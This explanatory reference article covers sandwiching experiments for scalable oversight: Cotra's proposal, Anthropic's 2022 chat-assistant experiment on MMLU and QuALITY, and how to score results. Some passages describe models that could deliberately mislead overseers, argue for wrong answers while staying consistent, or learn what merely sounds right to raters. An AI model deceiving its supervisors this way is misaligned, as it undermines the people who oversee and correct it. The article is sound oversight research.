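# Sandwiching as a measure of progress in scalable oversight

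## What sandwiching is and what a usable metric would need

Sandwiching is an experimental design for testing whether people can supervise an AI system that is better than they are at some task. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed it in 2021. The researcher picks a model that is better at the task than one group of people, the non-experts, but worse than another, the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check the result.

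*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective once models reach broadly human-level performance. This was hard to study directly in 2022 because no system yet outperformed people across the board. Sandwiching avoids this difficulty by requiring only that the model be better than the particular people who supervise it.

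### Knowledge that the raters cannot check

Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing, much of it about symptoms and remedies. She therefore suspected that the model could give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But by default it continues text the way a random internet user might, so the advice it gives is worse than the advice it could give. Bowman and colleagues use the same example and point out that GPT-3 had absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a lot of outdated or debunked research and uninformed social media posts.

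The usual way to close such a gap is training on human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and developers adjust the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Cotra's reference point was a 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues, which Paul Christiano led at OpenAI. They trained a language model this way to summarise Reddit posts, and its summaries were better than the posters' own. When they optimised too strongly for predicted ratings, the summaries became repetitive or offensive, so they added a penalty for straying far from human-written examples.

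That project worked partly because the raters could tell a good summary from a bad one. With health advice they often can't, and raters who can't tell sound advice from plausible nonsense will reward whatever sounds right. Their ratings then fail to draw out what the model knows, and can't be used to check whether the training worked. Cotra asked how to get the best advice the model can give when the people involved understand less than it does, and how they can tell whether they have got it.

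Sandwiching assumes a difference between a model that cannot do a task and one that can but does not. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if some small-to-moderate intervention makes it perform well, such as further training on a moderate amount of good data or a few worked examples in the prompt. They call it misaligned if it is capable but performs poorly when simply asked to do the task. This definition is broad, since a model that only needs five examples to perform well counts as misaligned. Diagnosing misalignment requires showing that the same model gives better answers under better supervision, because poor answers alone could also mean the model is not capable. In a sandwiching experiment, showing this is the experts' job.

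Sandwiching tests protocols, which are fixed procedures by which a weaker party gets answers or training signals from a stronger model. The simplest protocol is to let people chat with the model. In debate, two models (or one model playing both sides) argue for opposing answers before a judge, who picks one. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. Debate pushes a model to make the best case for a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues regard this as an advantage for sandwiching because even a model that normally behaves well will then try to mislead, which makes the test harder and more realistic.

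### The 2021 proposal

Cotra wanted researchers to work on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no simple automatic score. She thought AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, was a poor case study despite being far better than any human, because wins and losses already supply all the training signal it needs. She preferred tasks like summarising, giving advice, and writing stories or code. A project would look for a training procedure that lets a group of ordinary people, such as crowd workers, teach a model to do such a task better than they could, and ideally to a standard they couldn't recognise unaided.

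Sandwiching was her suggestion for taking this one step beyond the summarisation project. She gave three examples:

- Expert software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot code, or could not solve the puzzles, then try to match that performance by some process of their own.
- Specialists in a field such as economics or physics train a model to answer long-form questions. People who know very little about the field try to match it.
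- Fluent bilinguals train a model to translate between English and French. People who are fluent in one language and have at most a dictionary for the other try to match it.

She guessed that if the non-experts succeeded, it would be through some mixture of four kinds of help. Models could explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers for them. Researchers could divide a problem among many people. The model could explain its reasons in simpler terms. And researchers could train the non-experts better and separate their good judgments from noise. She also allowed that the models of 2021 might be too weak for any of this.

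Bowman and colleagues later described the design as a procedure with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and mean well but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. The model has most of what the task requires but does not reliably apply it. The experts have the skill, make a good-faith effort to judge, and serve only as a reference. In an inner loop, the non-experts keep trying to get the model to perform well until they are convinced that it does. The experts then compare the outcome with what the same kind of model achieves under their own careful supervision. An outer loop repeats the exercise with revised methods. The ultimate aim is a method that lets non-experts get the inner loop right on the first attempt without expert correction, because nobody will be able to provide that correction for a model that surpasses every expert.

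The exercise only has a point if experts and their data play no part in training. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, stressed this rule in the comments on the proposal and predicted that many readers would miss it. Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have made it more prominent. Without the rule, the health example is easy, because one could collect a lot of advice written by doctors and train the model on it. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried about this, though he didn't frame it as a breach of the rules. The expert-trained model in each of Cotra's examples is therefore only a target, which the non-experts have to reach without expert data.

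Bowman and colleagues extend the ban to existing written materials, so non-clinicians in the health example may not consult the medical literature. GPT-3 learned some of what it knows about medicine from that literature, so the ban has to apply only to the supervision, not to the model's original training. Otherwise there would be no medical knowledge to elicit. Cotra also wanted to exclude any expertise built into the non-experts' tools, and any of the researchers' own knowledge of a field that would not carry over to other fields.

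Cotra described sandwiching as a kind of project, not a score, and said that whether a given project counted was a matter of degree. The goal was to match the experts' performance, but she didn't specify how to express a result that fell just short or how to compare a result in coding with one in translation. The claim to measure progress came from Bowman and colleagues, in the title of their 2022 paper. They still described sandwiching as "as-yet-untested" before running a simplified version. Their outer loop also ends in a judgment rather than a score, covering whether a type of method suffices and, if it doesn't, how often and how harmfully it fails.

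The idea of running experiments on the human half of the problem is older than sandwiching. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that aligning advanced AI with human values raises open questions about human rationality, emotion and bias that only experiments can settle. In the extract in *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, they say these experiments should not wait for better machine learning. They also expected some problems to show up only in realistic settings, such as a conversation about a value-laden question, and not in video games or toy simulations. Cotra's version did have to wait, because it needed models that might beat people at fuzzy tasks, and by her account researchers had none until about 2019.

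### Four requirements for a good project

Later in 2021, another researcher built on the proposal by listing four requirements for a sandwiching project to be worth running. Most of them concern the choice of task.

Sandwiching requires an aligned metric, a measure of success based on expert judgment or some other source of truth. It also requires a narrowly superhuman model, one that can do better than the people who will supervise it. Researchers can check this by training the model directly on the aligned metric, though that may be expensive. To make the supervisors worse than the model, researchers can restrict ordinary people by capping their time or hiding part of the input, or they can recruit people who lack the relevant expertise, such as in law or medicine. Restricting people is easier to set up, but the researcher conceded that it weakens the analogy with future models.

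The third requirement is headroom, meaning that simple methods must fall well short of the best possible performance, and must do so because the training signal is poor, not merely because the model is weak. In the weaker version of this requirement, a larger model would also do better, but much better results are possible at the model's present size. In the stronger version, larger models do no better or level off far below the optimum. The researcher accepted the weaker version but hoped for the stronger one because it is closer to the future situation. The last requirement is a natural, simple approach that looks likely to beat the baseline.

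The researcher rated an example to show how this works. A model answers questions about documents so long that they nearly fill its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Its human supervisors each see only snippets of about 200 tokens, or perhaps 150 words. The questions are fairly simple but require information from several parts of the text. William Saunders suggested training one model to judge whether a snippet supports an answer, a second to search the whole document for the snippet the first is most likely to accept as support, and a third to choose an answer that probably has good support.

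| Requirement | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned metric | 5 of 5 | People who read the whole document can say whether the answer is right |
| Narrowly superhuman model | 3 of 5 | The model is superior only because of an artificial limit on what people see, and questions that current models can solve may be too easy to oversee |
| Headroom | 2 of 5 | Simple baselines may already do nearly as well as a better training signal would, and a larger model would certainly help |
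| Natural plan of attack | 4 of 5 | The three-model plan is reasonable, but a snippet out of context can mislead and some questions take several steps |

Headroom received the lowest mark. A task can have a perfect answer key and a sensible method and still leave little for better oversight to improve. This is a much bigger problem for a measure that researchers want to reuse than for a single experiment, because headroom can only shrink as the models behind the baselines improve.

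Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, remarked that the four requirements put less emphasis on fuzzy tasks than Cotra had, because good metrics are hard to find for such tasks. He thought the two approaches were compatible, since one still wants the best metric available. But the tasks that most resemble the long-run problem are the hardest to score, and the tasks that are easiest to score tend to have answer keys, which ordinary training can exploit. Steiner raised moral questions as an extreme case, asking which group is the expert reference if crowd workers and ethicists disagree about abortion. Wentworth replied that he did not consider disagreement between people a central problem for safe AI, since an AI that reliably did what one randomly chosen person wanted would probably turn out reasonably well. Even if he is right, a score needs a reference that both sides accept, and moral questions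 like this one don't have one.

### What people expected of it

When Cotra made her proposal, much alignment research was conceptual, and outsiders found it hard to assess. She expected that funders and peers could more easily judge whether a paper on aligning existing models was progress, which would help the field agree on standards and train newcomers. In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky over a draft, she defended her emphasis on less capable supervisors partly on the ground that it is easy to tell whether one has made progress. In the Alignment Newsletter issue *The case for practicing alignment work on GPT-3*, Shah similarly presented the proposal as an answer to the complaint that safety work is hard to do well without feedback loops.

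Wentworth found sandwiching the most promising part of the proposal but was pessimistic about solving it. He put 80% probability on nobody being able to solve it in a way that generalises across domains without major conceptual progress. He worried that people get what they can measure. A model that learns from human approval produces outputs that look good to humans, and those outputs will also impress investors and engineers, even if they are bad. Sandwiching appealed to him because the experts who judge the outputs at the end are harder to impress.

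Wentworth argued from cases outside AI. A business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but knows no law works with a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. Together they would usually end up with a worse contract than an owner who is herself an expert in contracts. He thought people had not fixed this problem despite having had centuries to do so. He had seen the same problem with product designers who can't code and with mortgage customers who don't understand mortgages.

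Shah replied that the owner could study the relevant law for a year and then do as well as the expert. Having people do this would be absurd, but he thought an AI scheme, iterated amplification, might approximate it. In this scheme, many copies of a model or person each answer a small part of a question, and the combined answers are used to train a stronger model. Wentworth doubted that splitting work among many short-lived thinkers resembles one person thinking for a long time, and said the scheme assumes that problems factor. Cotra agreed that it does, since the question of how good a proposed action is must break down into sub-questions of manageable size. Whether it does was an open empirical question. Her general answer to the 80% was that too few people had tried the problem for anyone to say whether it was fairly easy or very hard.

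These two expectations are compatible. Wentworth also thought that attempts at the problem would be valuable, and that their failures might lead to some of the missing concepts. A problem that remains unsolved for years can be a better measure of progress than one solved quickly, as long as partial success is visible. When a reader later asked Cotra whether her darker writing on AI takeover meant she had given up on sandwiching, she answered that she was still fairly optimistic about it, and that carefully constructed versions of debate and amplification could be tested this way.

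### Six conditions for a metric

A handful of convincing successes in different domains would refute Wentworth's prediction. But Cotra hopes sandwiching will let outsiders see whether the field is making progress, which requires comparable results from different teams and years. Neither Cotra nor Bowman and colleagues set out what would make results comparable, so the six conditions below are this reference's own.

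1. An agreed score. Different teams have to calculate the same quantity from their experiments. "The non-experts matched the experts" is a result anyone can recognise, but most results will fall short of it, and then it matters how each team expresses the shortfall.

2. A measured floor and ceiling. The floor is the score without the protocol and the ceiling is the score under expert supervision. Suppose non-experts reach 75% with a protocol. If they reach 50% without it and experts reach 80%, the protocol covers most of the distance. If they start at 70% and experts reach 95%, it covers a fifth. A team that assumes either figure instead of measuring it can't tell which situation it is in.

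3. A score that rises with better oversight and not merely with a better model. If a team swaps in a stronger model, keeps the protocol as it was and sees the result go up, it has learned something about the model. This is where the distinction between weak and strong headroom bites, since in the weak case the two causes are mixed from the start.

4. Affordable repetition. Each new model and protocol calls for another round, with non-experts who haven't already learned the answers and experts who can check the work. Repetition has a second cost, which Yudkowsky pointed out in the exchange over the draft: the experts' verdict is a good check only if researchers don't try too many times. Every verdict tells them something about what experts approve of, and after enough rounds expert knowledge has found its way into the method after all.

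5. Headroom that lasts. The model must stay below the experts and above the non-experts, and simple methods must keep falling short, for long enough that a series of results can accumulate. Cotra's formula fixes the two groups of people, while the models keep improving.

6. Some bearing on models beyond all experts. Cotra's argument here was inductive. If the same techniques work across several domains and for people at several levels of skill, and if no expert knowledge has leaked into them, she saw no particular reason for them to stop working when a model moves from slightly below the best humans to slightly above. She suggested ways to test the next step too, such as giving both hedge fund analysts and ordinary people the best available assistance and checking whether they train similar stock-picking models. Yudkowsky thought the induction needed much more hedging. A method might work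 only while the model is too weak to model human psychology in detail, or only under light optimisation, or only while the world in which the model acts resembles the one in which it trained. He wanted researchers to list such conditions explicitly, because a good score obtained while all of them hold says little about a model for which one of them has failed.

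## The first experiment, run by Anthropic in 2022

Bowman and colleagues published the first experiment modelled on Cotra's proposal on 4 November 2022. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. They asked ten people to answer hard multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that often got such questions wrong. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The scores describe one model from 2022, so the researchers' method and the shortcuts they took are of more lasting interest.

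### The simplest method

Bowman and colleagues describe an inner loop, in which non-experts work on a model until they trust it, and an outer loop, in which experts check the result. To stop at the right time, the non-experts need justified confidence as well as good answers. If they get 90% of the answers right but can't tell which ones, they can't know when they are done.

Any oversight method can be used in these loops. Besides debate, Bowman and colleagues mention market-making, a variant that Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, in which a single model produces the arguments that most change a judge's belief. They also mention methods in which a second model helps people supervise the first by criticising its outputs, and people then supervise the critic in the same way. For their own experiment they chose plain conversation, which they call a trivial baseline. They saw it as the obvious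 place to start, though they didn't expect it to be the most fruitful approach in the end.

The experiment covered only a small part of the full procedure. Participants questioned the model until they settled on an answer, and the researchers checked the answers against a key. They did not retrain the model, use a panel of experts or run a second round with a revised method. Bowman and colleagues had the more basic aim of showing that careful people did badly on the tasks when working alone and much better when they could talk to the model. The tasks would be unsuitable for sandwiching if people already did well alone, and methods that rely on the model's help would have little useful help to draw on if talking to it didn't improve people's answers much.

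### Tasks, participants and interface

The first task came from MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, taken largely from practice tests freely available online. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the set. Bowman and colleagues expected their model to know a lot of specialist material that ordinary participants don't, but to be rather poor at putting it together, so the person would have something to contribute.

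The second task came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, many of them short stories. An educated English speaker can answer them after reading the text, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes. Pang, Parrish and colleagues, in *QuALITY* (2021), had already tested whether people could answer the questions by skimming. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read a question, saw the passage for 45 seconds, and then had five seconds to answer after it disappeared. The questions that these workers mostly got wrong make up the hard part of the set.

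The MMLU participants were non-experts because they lacked knowledge, and the QuALITY participants because they lacked time. A time limit is the more artificial handicap, but researchers can find out how well similar people would do without it.

The data-labelling start-up Surge AI recruited and trained ten people, five for each task, and paid them at least $20 an hour. They got no bonus for correct answers, but Bowman and colleagues thought everyone made a serious effort. Each participant sent them several pages of questions and comments. Each one answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

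The researchers then dropped one outlier from each group. Without the model, the MMLU outlier scored 84%, while the other four people averaged 57%. The QuALITY outlier scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Both outliers had beaten the model's best result, so they had little to gain from its help. From other interactions with them, the researchers concluded that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. All the human results come from the remaining eight people.

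Participants saw a chat window beside the question, the four answers and a five-step confidence scale. The interface did not pass the question to the model, so participants had to decide what to ask. For QuALITY, the model received the whole text at the start, and participants could scroll through it. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's context, but participants could still read it. This helped because the model tended not to contradict itself and would shape later replies to fit an earlier mistake. After participants answered each question, the system showed them the correct answer.

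For comparison, the researchers also tested the model without a human partner:

- They gave it each question directly and took the answer letter to which it assigned the highest probability.
- On MMLU they also put five questions with their correct answers in front of each new one. QuALITY texts were too long for this.
- They asked the model to reason step by step, drew 20 attempts at the reasoning, and kept the one that their reward model rated highest. The model then answered on the basis of that attempt. On MMLU they included the five solved questions here as well.

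### What the scores were

Besides accuracy, Bowman and colleagues report calibration error, which is low when people (or models) are right about as often as their confidence suggests. They sorted answers into five groups by confidence, centred on 25%, 42%, 60%, 80% and 100%. For each group they took the difference between the central confidence and the share of correct answers, then averaged the five differences. For example, if 39% of answers in the 42% group are correct, that group's error is 3 points.

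They also combined the four participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. For each option, they multiplied the probabilities the participants gave it, and they chose the option with the largest product. Someone who is only 25% sure, which is guessing among four options, has no influence on the outcome.

| Condition | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy (%) | QuALITY calibration error |
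|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2 | 6 | 48.6 | 17 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 10 | 50.0 | 15 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 6 | 59.2 | 7 |
| Model, five solved examples | 61.9 | 4 | n/a | n/a |
| Model, best of 20 reasoning attempts | 65.6 | 16 | 66.9 | 17 |
| People with the model, average | 75.4 | 12 | 76.8 | 7 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 18 | 86.0 | 11 |
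| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | n/a | 93.5 | n/a |

People using the model beat the model's best result by about 10 points on both tasks, and each of them scored above 71%. They beat their own unaided average by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The researchers' introduction mentions a gain of up to 36 points, which is the largest in the table and is the difference between the two QuALITY votes.

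These are big gains for such a simple method, but the samples are small. A person who scores 75% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points from the choice of questions alone, and all four participants in a group answered the same 100. Participants answered different questions when working unaided, and the model was scored on the full validation sets, the parts of each dataset that researchers use for development. The 10-point lead over the model is therefore less certain than the improvement over people's own unaided scores.

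On QuALITY the model scored clearly higher than the participants, even when asked directly. On MMLU, when asked directly, it got 57.2%, exactly the participants' average. It moved ahead when the researchers gave it five solved questions, whose solutions were expert labels. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison artificially strong, but justify it by noting that the participants saw correct answers too. When the four unaided participants voted, they matched the model's best score.

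The floor and the ceiling on MMLU are also uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues had already reported that unspecialised Mechanical Turk workers got 34.5%, almost 23 points below Surge's recruits, though Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to test people on MMLU. Formatting errors in the questions, which MMLU's maintainers had fixed by the time of the Anthropic experiment, may explain part of the difference. Still, the floor depends heavily on whom a team hires and how. The 90% for experts is a rounded estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they could find one, such as 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess elsewhere. The QuALITY ceiling was measured, but on people who had no time limit and whose only expertise was having read the text. Bowman and colleagues compared the scores but did not calculate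 what share of the gap between floor and ceiling the chat had closed.

### Confidence rose faster than accuracy

With the model's help, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY, in both cases by more than their accuracy did. On QuALITY this mostly improved their calibration, because unaided participants had been underconfident and the increase brought their confidence close to their real accuracy. On MMLU, unaided participants' confidence had been about right, and they became somewhat overconfident with the model.

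The joint answers are more worrying. The assisted vote had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. This group therefore contained about 16 of the vote's 22 MMLU mistakes. On QuALITY, the vote reached maximum confidence on 89 questions and was right on 88% of those, so about 11 of its 14 mistakes were in the most confident group. Someone who double-checked only the 16 MMLU answers below maximum confidence would have found about 6 of the 22 errors.

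The voting rule is probably part of the explanation. It multiplies participants' probabilities, which treats them as independent sources. If two participants are each 80% sure of the same option, the rule gives that option about 98% once the four options are rescaled to add up to 100%. But the participants had all consulted the same model, and when it misled one of them it could easily mislead the others. The MMLU results fit this explanation, since pooling answers added almost 9 points for people working alone and fewer than 3 for people with the model. On QuALITY the pattern was reversed, with pooling adding 1 point for people working alone and 9 for people with the model, perhaps because participants with five minutes each checked different parts of a long text.

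Bowman and colleagues expected that calibration training would have helped, and that better confidence ratings might also have improved the votes, but they didn't test this.

### How participants questioned the model

MMLU conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two resets. QuALITY conversations were shorter, averaging 6.3 turns with hardly any resets, most likely because of the time limit. The researchers used the transcripts and the participants' notes to identify tactics that participants had found useful.

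On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on long chains of reasoning, and least of all on arithmetic. Many asked it for definitions and specific facts before asking for an answer. One explained that this kept them from being "primed into believing false answers". Bowman and colleagues note that earlier research by Gagan Bansal and others similarly found that human-AI teams do worse when the AI presents its answer before the person has had a chance to try the problem.

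In one question, for example, a land seller's deed limited later buyers to single-family houses on plots of at least two acres, and the participant had to choose the legal term for such a restriction. The participant reset the model, asked it to define three of the four terms one by one, and then asked which of them fitted a limit on plot size. The model chose "negative covenant." After another reset, the participant gave it the whole question and got the same answer, which was correct.

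Participants also turned the four options into separate true-or-false questions, resetting the conversation after each one, to expose inconsistencies. They asked the model for explicit steps and cross-examined it by combining several approaches on the same question. The model readily accepted corrections, which helped when a participant had spotted an error and hurt when the participant was wrong.

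QuALITY participants could check the model's claims by asking for verbatim quotations and searching the source text for them. Even a loose paraphrase often contained an unusual term, such as "radium gun", that led them to the right passage. They also included confirmed facts in their next question, for example asking why a character was absent from a party instead of whether he was there. The model was much less useful on questions of interpretation, where participants saw it invent details or rely on weak hints in the text.

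These tactics could fail. One MMLU question asked which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant asked the model about two of the options in separate true-or-false questions, resetting it before each, as other participants recommended. The model wrongly rejected authoritarian leadership, the correct answer, and its two replies disagreed about which style had produced the most work. Despite this warning sign, the participant chose democratic leadership. With QuALITY one can look up the passage, but MMLU participants had no way to look up the experiment.

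### Departures from Cotra's design

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Cotra asked for fuzzy tasks, training by the non-experts, and a target set by a model that experts had trained. Bowman and colleagues depart from this in several ways, two of which they present as deliberate "relaxations" that make a first experiment feasible. They expect researchers to remove these two once it becomes clearer which methods show promise.

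Participants could only talk to the model, and couldn't retrain it or look inside it. Bowman and colleagues argue that success under this restriction is almost as good as success in the full design, because if a person and a model together can reliably produce good answers, those answers could later serve as training data, given enough of them and a large enough model. But they didn't try this step, and the problem in Cotra's health example arises during training, when a model can learn what merely sounds right to its raters. Some of the training data would also have been wrong, including about a fifth of the MMLU answers that the group was surest of. Each answer also took a person a whole conversation. Cotra wanted evidence that the human effort would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times larger, and the experiment provides none.

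Both tasks came with answer keys, so the researchers didn't need experts at the end. This made the experiment cheap and the scoring unambiguous, but it removed Cotra's target, the best performance an expert could get out of the model. Bowman and colleagues concede that they can't easily measure this without experts. Their participants reached 75% on MMLU, and the expert estimate is 90%, but that estimate describes people taking exams. The experiment can't show whether specialists supervising the same model would have reached 77%, which would make the chat method nearly perfect, or 90%, which would mean it achieved only half of the possible improvement over the model alone.

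Participants saw the correct answer after each question. This is the most serious departure from real oversight, where nobody has the answers. The researchers did it so that participants could see which tactics worked and would try a wider range of them. They thought the questions were too varied for anyone to learn subject knowledge that would help on later ones. They also had participants do all the assisted questions first, so that any practice effect would raise the unaided scores and shrink the measured benefit of the model.

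That deals with the comparison between the two human conditions, but participants could still learn how far to trust the model by comparing its claims with the key. Knowing that it was good at history and bad at sums is useful expert feedback about the model, even if it teaches no history. The researchers also gave such feedback in the instructions for QuALITY, where they told participants that the assistant would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right if they simply asked it for the answer. As evidence that the effect was small, Bowman and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, with five of the eight participants improving. But with only 50 questions in each half, this comparison could easily miss a moderate effect, or anything that participants learned in their first few questions.

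For later work, the researchers planned to let participants practise on a different task from the one they would be tested on. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a set of slides on work in progress, describes debate experiments of this kind, in which judges get feedback on whether they were right only in a training domain.

Bowman and colleagues dropped two participants who scored unusually well without the model. Keeping them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The researchers call the selection effect real but unavoidable, since a sandwiching experiment needs non-experts who are worse than the model. They also recognise that it excludes people who already do well alone, whom the model might fail to help. A pre-test on separate questions would have been cleaner, because the researchers chose whom to drop using the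 same scores that serve as the floor. In a group of five, one exclusion moves the average a long way.

### What Anthropic claimed

Bowman and colleagues give six reasons not to trust plain chat to oversee more capable systems, including the relaxations, the revealed answers and the dropped participants.

The fourth is that people can get only the information the model gives when asked directly. The model may hold more information that could be extracted only with other incentives or by reading its internal workings, and overseeing very capable systems may depend on that information. The fifth is that the results aren't good enough for high-stakes use, because participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims and gave very confident wrong answers. The last is that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had already had some training on this sort of task, whereas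 oversight will matter most when people ask a model for something quite unlike what it was trained to do.

The experiment also differed from the cases that worry safety researchers because the developers had trained the assistant to be helpful, and nothing in the set-up rewarded it for misleading anyone. Participants caught many of its unintentional errors by asking the same question twice, but a model that argued for a wrong answer on purpose could take care to stay consistent.

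The researchers described the experiment as a proof of concept and an encouraging sign that scalable oversight could be studied with the models available at the time. They said that two existing datasets suit sandwiching well, and that a simple conversation with the model helps people with questions that neither can answer reliably alone. They also took the improvement over the model's own scores as preliminary evidence that the model was misaligned, by which they meant that it could do better than it did when simply asked. The participants' own knowledge may also have contributed to the improvement, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, who reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025), concluded that it probably had.

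The claim about feasibility is better supported than the claim about the model. Ten people and a few hundred questions were enough to show a large effect on two quite different tasks, and other teams could repeat the experiment with the same public datasets. MMLU was a weaker fit than claimed, since the model only matched the average participant when asked directly.

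## How a result becomes a score

The 2022 experiment ended in a table of accuracies for people alone, people with the model, and experts. A team that tried sandwiching on translation would end up with three quite different numbers. To compare the two results, somebody has to reduce each set to one figure. The obvious candidate is the gap recovered, the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that a protocol covers:

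gap recovered = (protocol score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A protocol scores 0 if it matches the floor, 1 if it matches the experts, and less than 0 if it does worse than the floor. Researchers who train strong models on weaker models' labels call the same ratio "performance gap recovered". Bowman and colleagues didn't calculate it, but they published the figures needed. The scores in the next table were calculated for this report from those figures, with their expert estimates (90.0% on MMLU, 93.5% on QuALITY) as the ceiling.

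### One experiment, ten scores

| Protocol score | Floor | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the model, average | People alone, average | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| People with the model, average | Model, asked directly | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| People with the model, average | Model, best of 20 reasoning attempts | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | People alone, weighted vote | 0.50 | 0.83 |
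| People with the model, weighted vote | Model, best of 20 reasoning attempts | 0.51 | 0.72 |

These choices are all defensible, but they give the same QuALITY experiment scores from 0.37 to 0.83. The choice of floor also changes which task looks better. With people alone as the floor, chatting with the model scored 0.63 on QuALITY and 0.55 on MMLU. With the best-prompted model as the floor, it scored 0.37 on QuALITY and 0.40 on MMLU.

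The score depends most on the choice of floor. If the floor is the accuracy of people working alone, the score measures how much the model helps them, but oversight is about what people add to the model, which is measured by using the model's own accuracy as the floor. A participant who copied the best-prompted model's answers would get 66.9% on QuALITY and, with people alone as the floor, would score 0.41 without doing any oversight. On MMLU, the same participant would score 0.26. The higher of the two floors is therefore the safer default, because non-experts can always defer to the model, and a protocol that takes up their time has to do better than that.

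In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the choice of floor decides whether the score is positive. Their participants got 55% of questions right before talking to a model and 71% afterwards, but the model got 75% when asked directly. With a perfect score as the ceiling, the fraction of the gap recovered is 0.36 from the human floor and −0.16 from the model floor.

A model floor depends on how hard the researchers try to get good answers from the model, so a team that puts little effort into its baseline gets a better score for its protocol. On MMLU, the gap recovered is 0.55 if they just ask the model for its answer, 0.48 if they add five solved examples and 0.40 if they take the best of 20 reasoning attempts.

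The ceiling is uncertain too. If the rounded 90% for experts on MMLU were really 87%, the score measured from the unaided floor would be 0.61 instead of 0.55, and if it were 95%, the score would be 0.48. Cotra's ceiling is the best that experts could get out of the same model. If that were 77%, the score would be 0.92. Errors in the ceiling also matter more as protocols improve. If G is the gap recovered, a one-point error in the ceiling shifts the score in proportion to G, and a one-point error in the floor shifts it in proportion to 1 − G. At a score of 0.9, an error in the ceiling therefore changes the score nine times as much as an equal error in the floor.

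Researchers must also decide whether to count individual answers or a group's vote. Voting helped the assisted participants on QuALITY far more than the unaided ones, so comparing the two groups' votes gives a ratio of 0.83. But each voted answer takes four people's time, which the ratio doesn't account for. The ratio also doesn't reflect confidence. The model's help made participants overconfident on MMLU, but the ratio would be the same if their calibration had improved.

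The spread does little harm in a single paper, since readers can look up the raw accuracies. It is a much bigger problem for a series of results from different teams. Suppose a team runs debate on QuALITY and reports a gap recovered of 0.60. That is a large advance on 0.37, roughly level with 0.63, and a setback from 0.83, although those three scores all describe the same chat experiment. To make results comparable, teams would have to fix the scoring choices in advance, along with a prompting budget for the model baseline and the number of people per answer.

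### The price of a five-point difference

Even with every definition settled, a score is only useful if it can separate a better protocol from a worse one. The following estimate is again this reference's own arithmetic. Take two protocols whose true accuracies lie 5 points apart, near 75%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The standard formula for comparing two proportions then gives

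answers per protocol ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,180

or roughly 1,200. The two numbers in brackets come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance, and 0.75 × 0.25 is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer at 75% accuracy. At five minutes per question, 1,200 answers take 100 hours. At $20 an hour, the minimum that Surge AI paid in 2022, that is $2,000 per protocol, before anyone has paid for recruitment, training, experts or the floor.

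Large companies can easily afford this, but the number of answers needed grows with the square of the precision. Detecting a 10-point difference takes only about 300 answers per protocol, while detecting a 2-point difference takes about 7,400, which would require more than 600 hours and cost more than $12,000. With 1,200 answers per protocol, the smallest detectable difference is about 5 points. On the MMLU figures, that is 0.15 of the gap measured from the human floor, or 0.20 of the gap measured from the best model floor. So with the human floor, 1,200 answers per protocol are enough to tell a score of 0.55 from one of 0.70, but not from one of 0.60.

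Five minutes is also optimistic. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants spent about seven minutes on each question, plus 18 minutes on training beforehand and 18 minutes on tests afterwards. They earned £18.16 for four answers, or about £4.50 per answer, and at that rate 1,200 answers would cost about £5,400. With 192 participants, the researchers could expect to detect a small effect of about 4 points, judging by how much participants' scores varied, but only in a comparison with the model's fixed score of 75%. Comparing two groups takes more participants, because both averages are uncertain.

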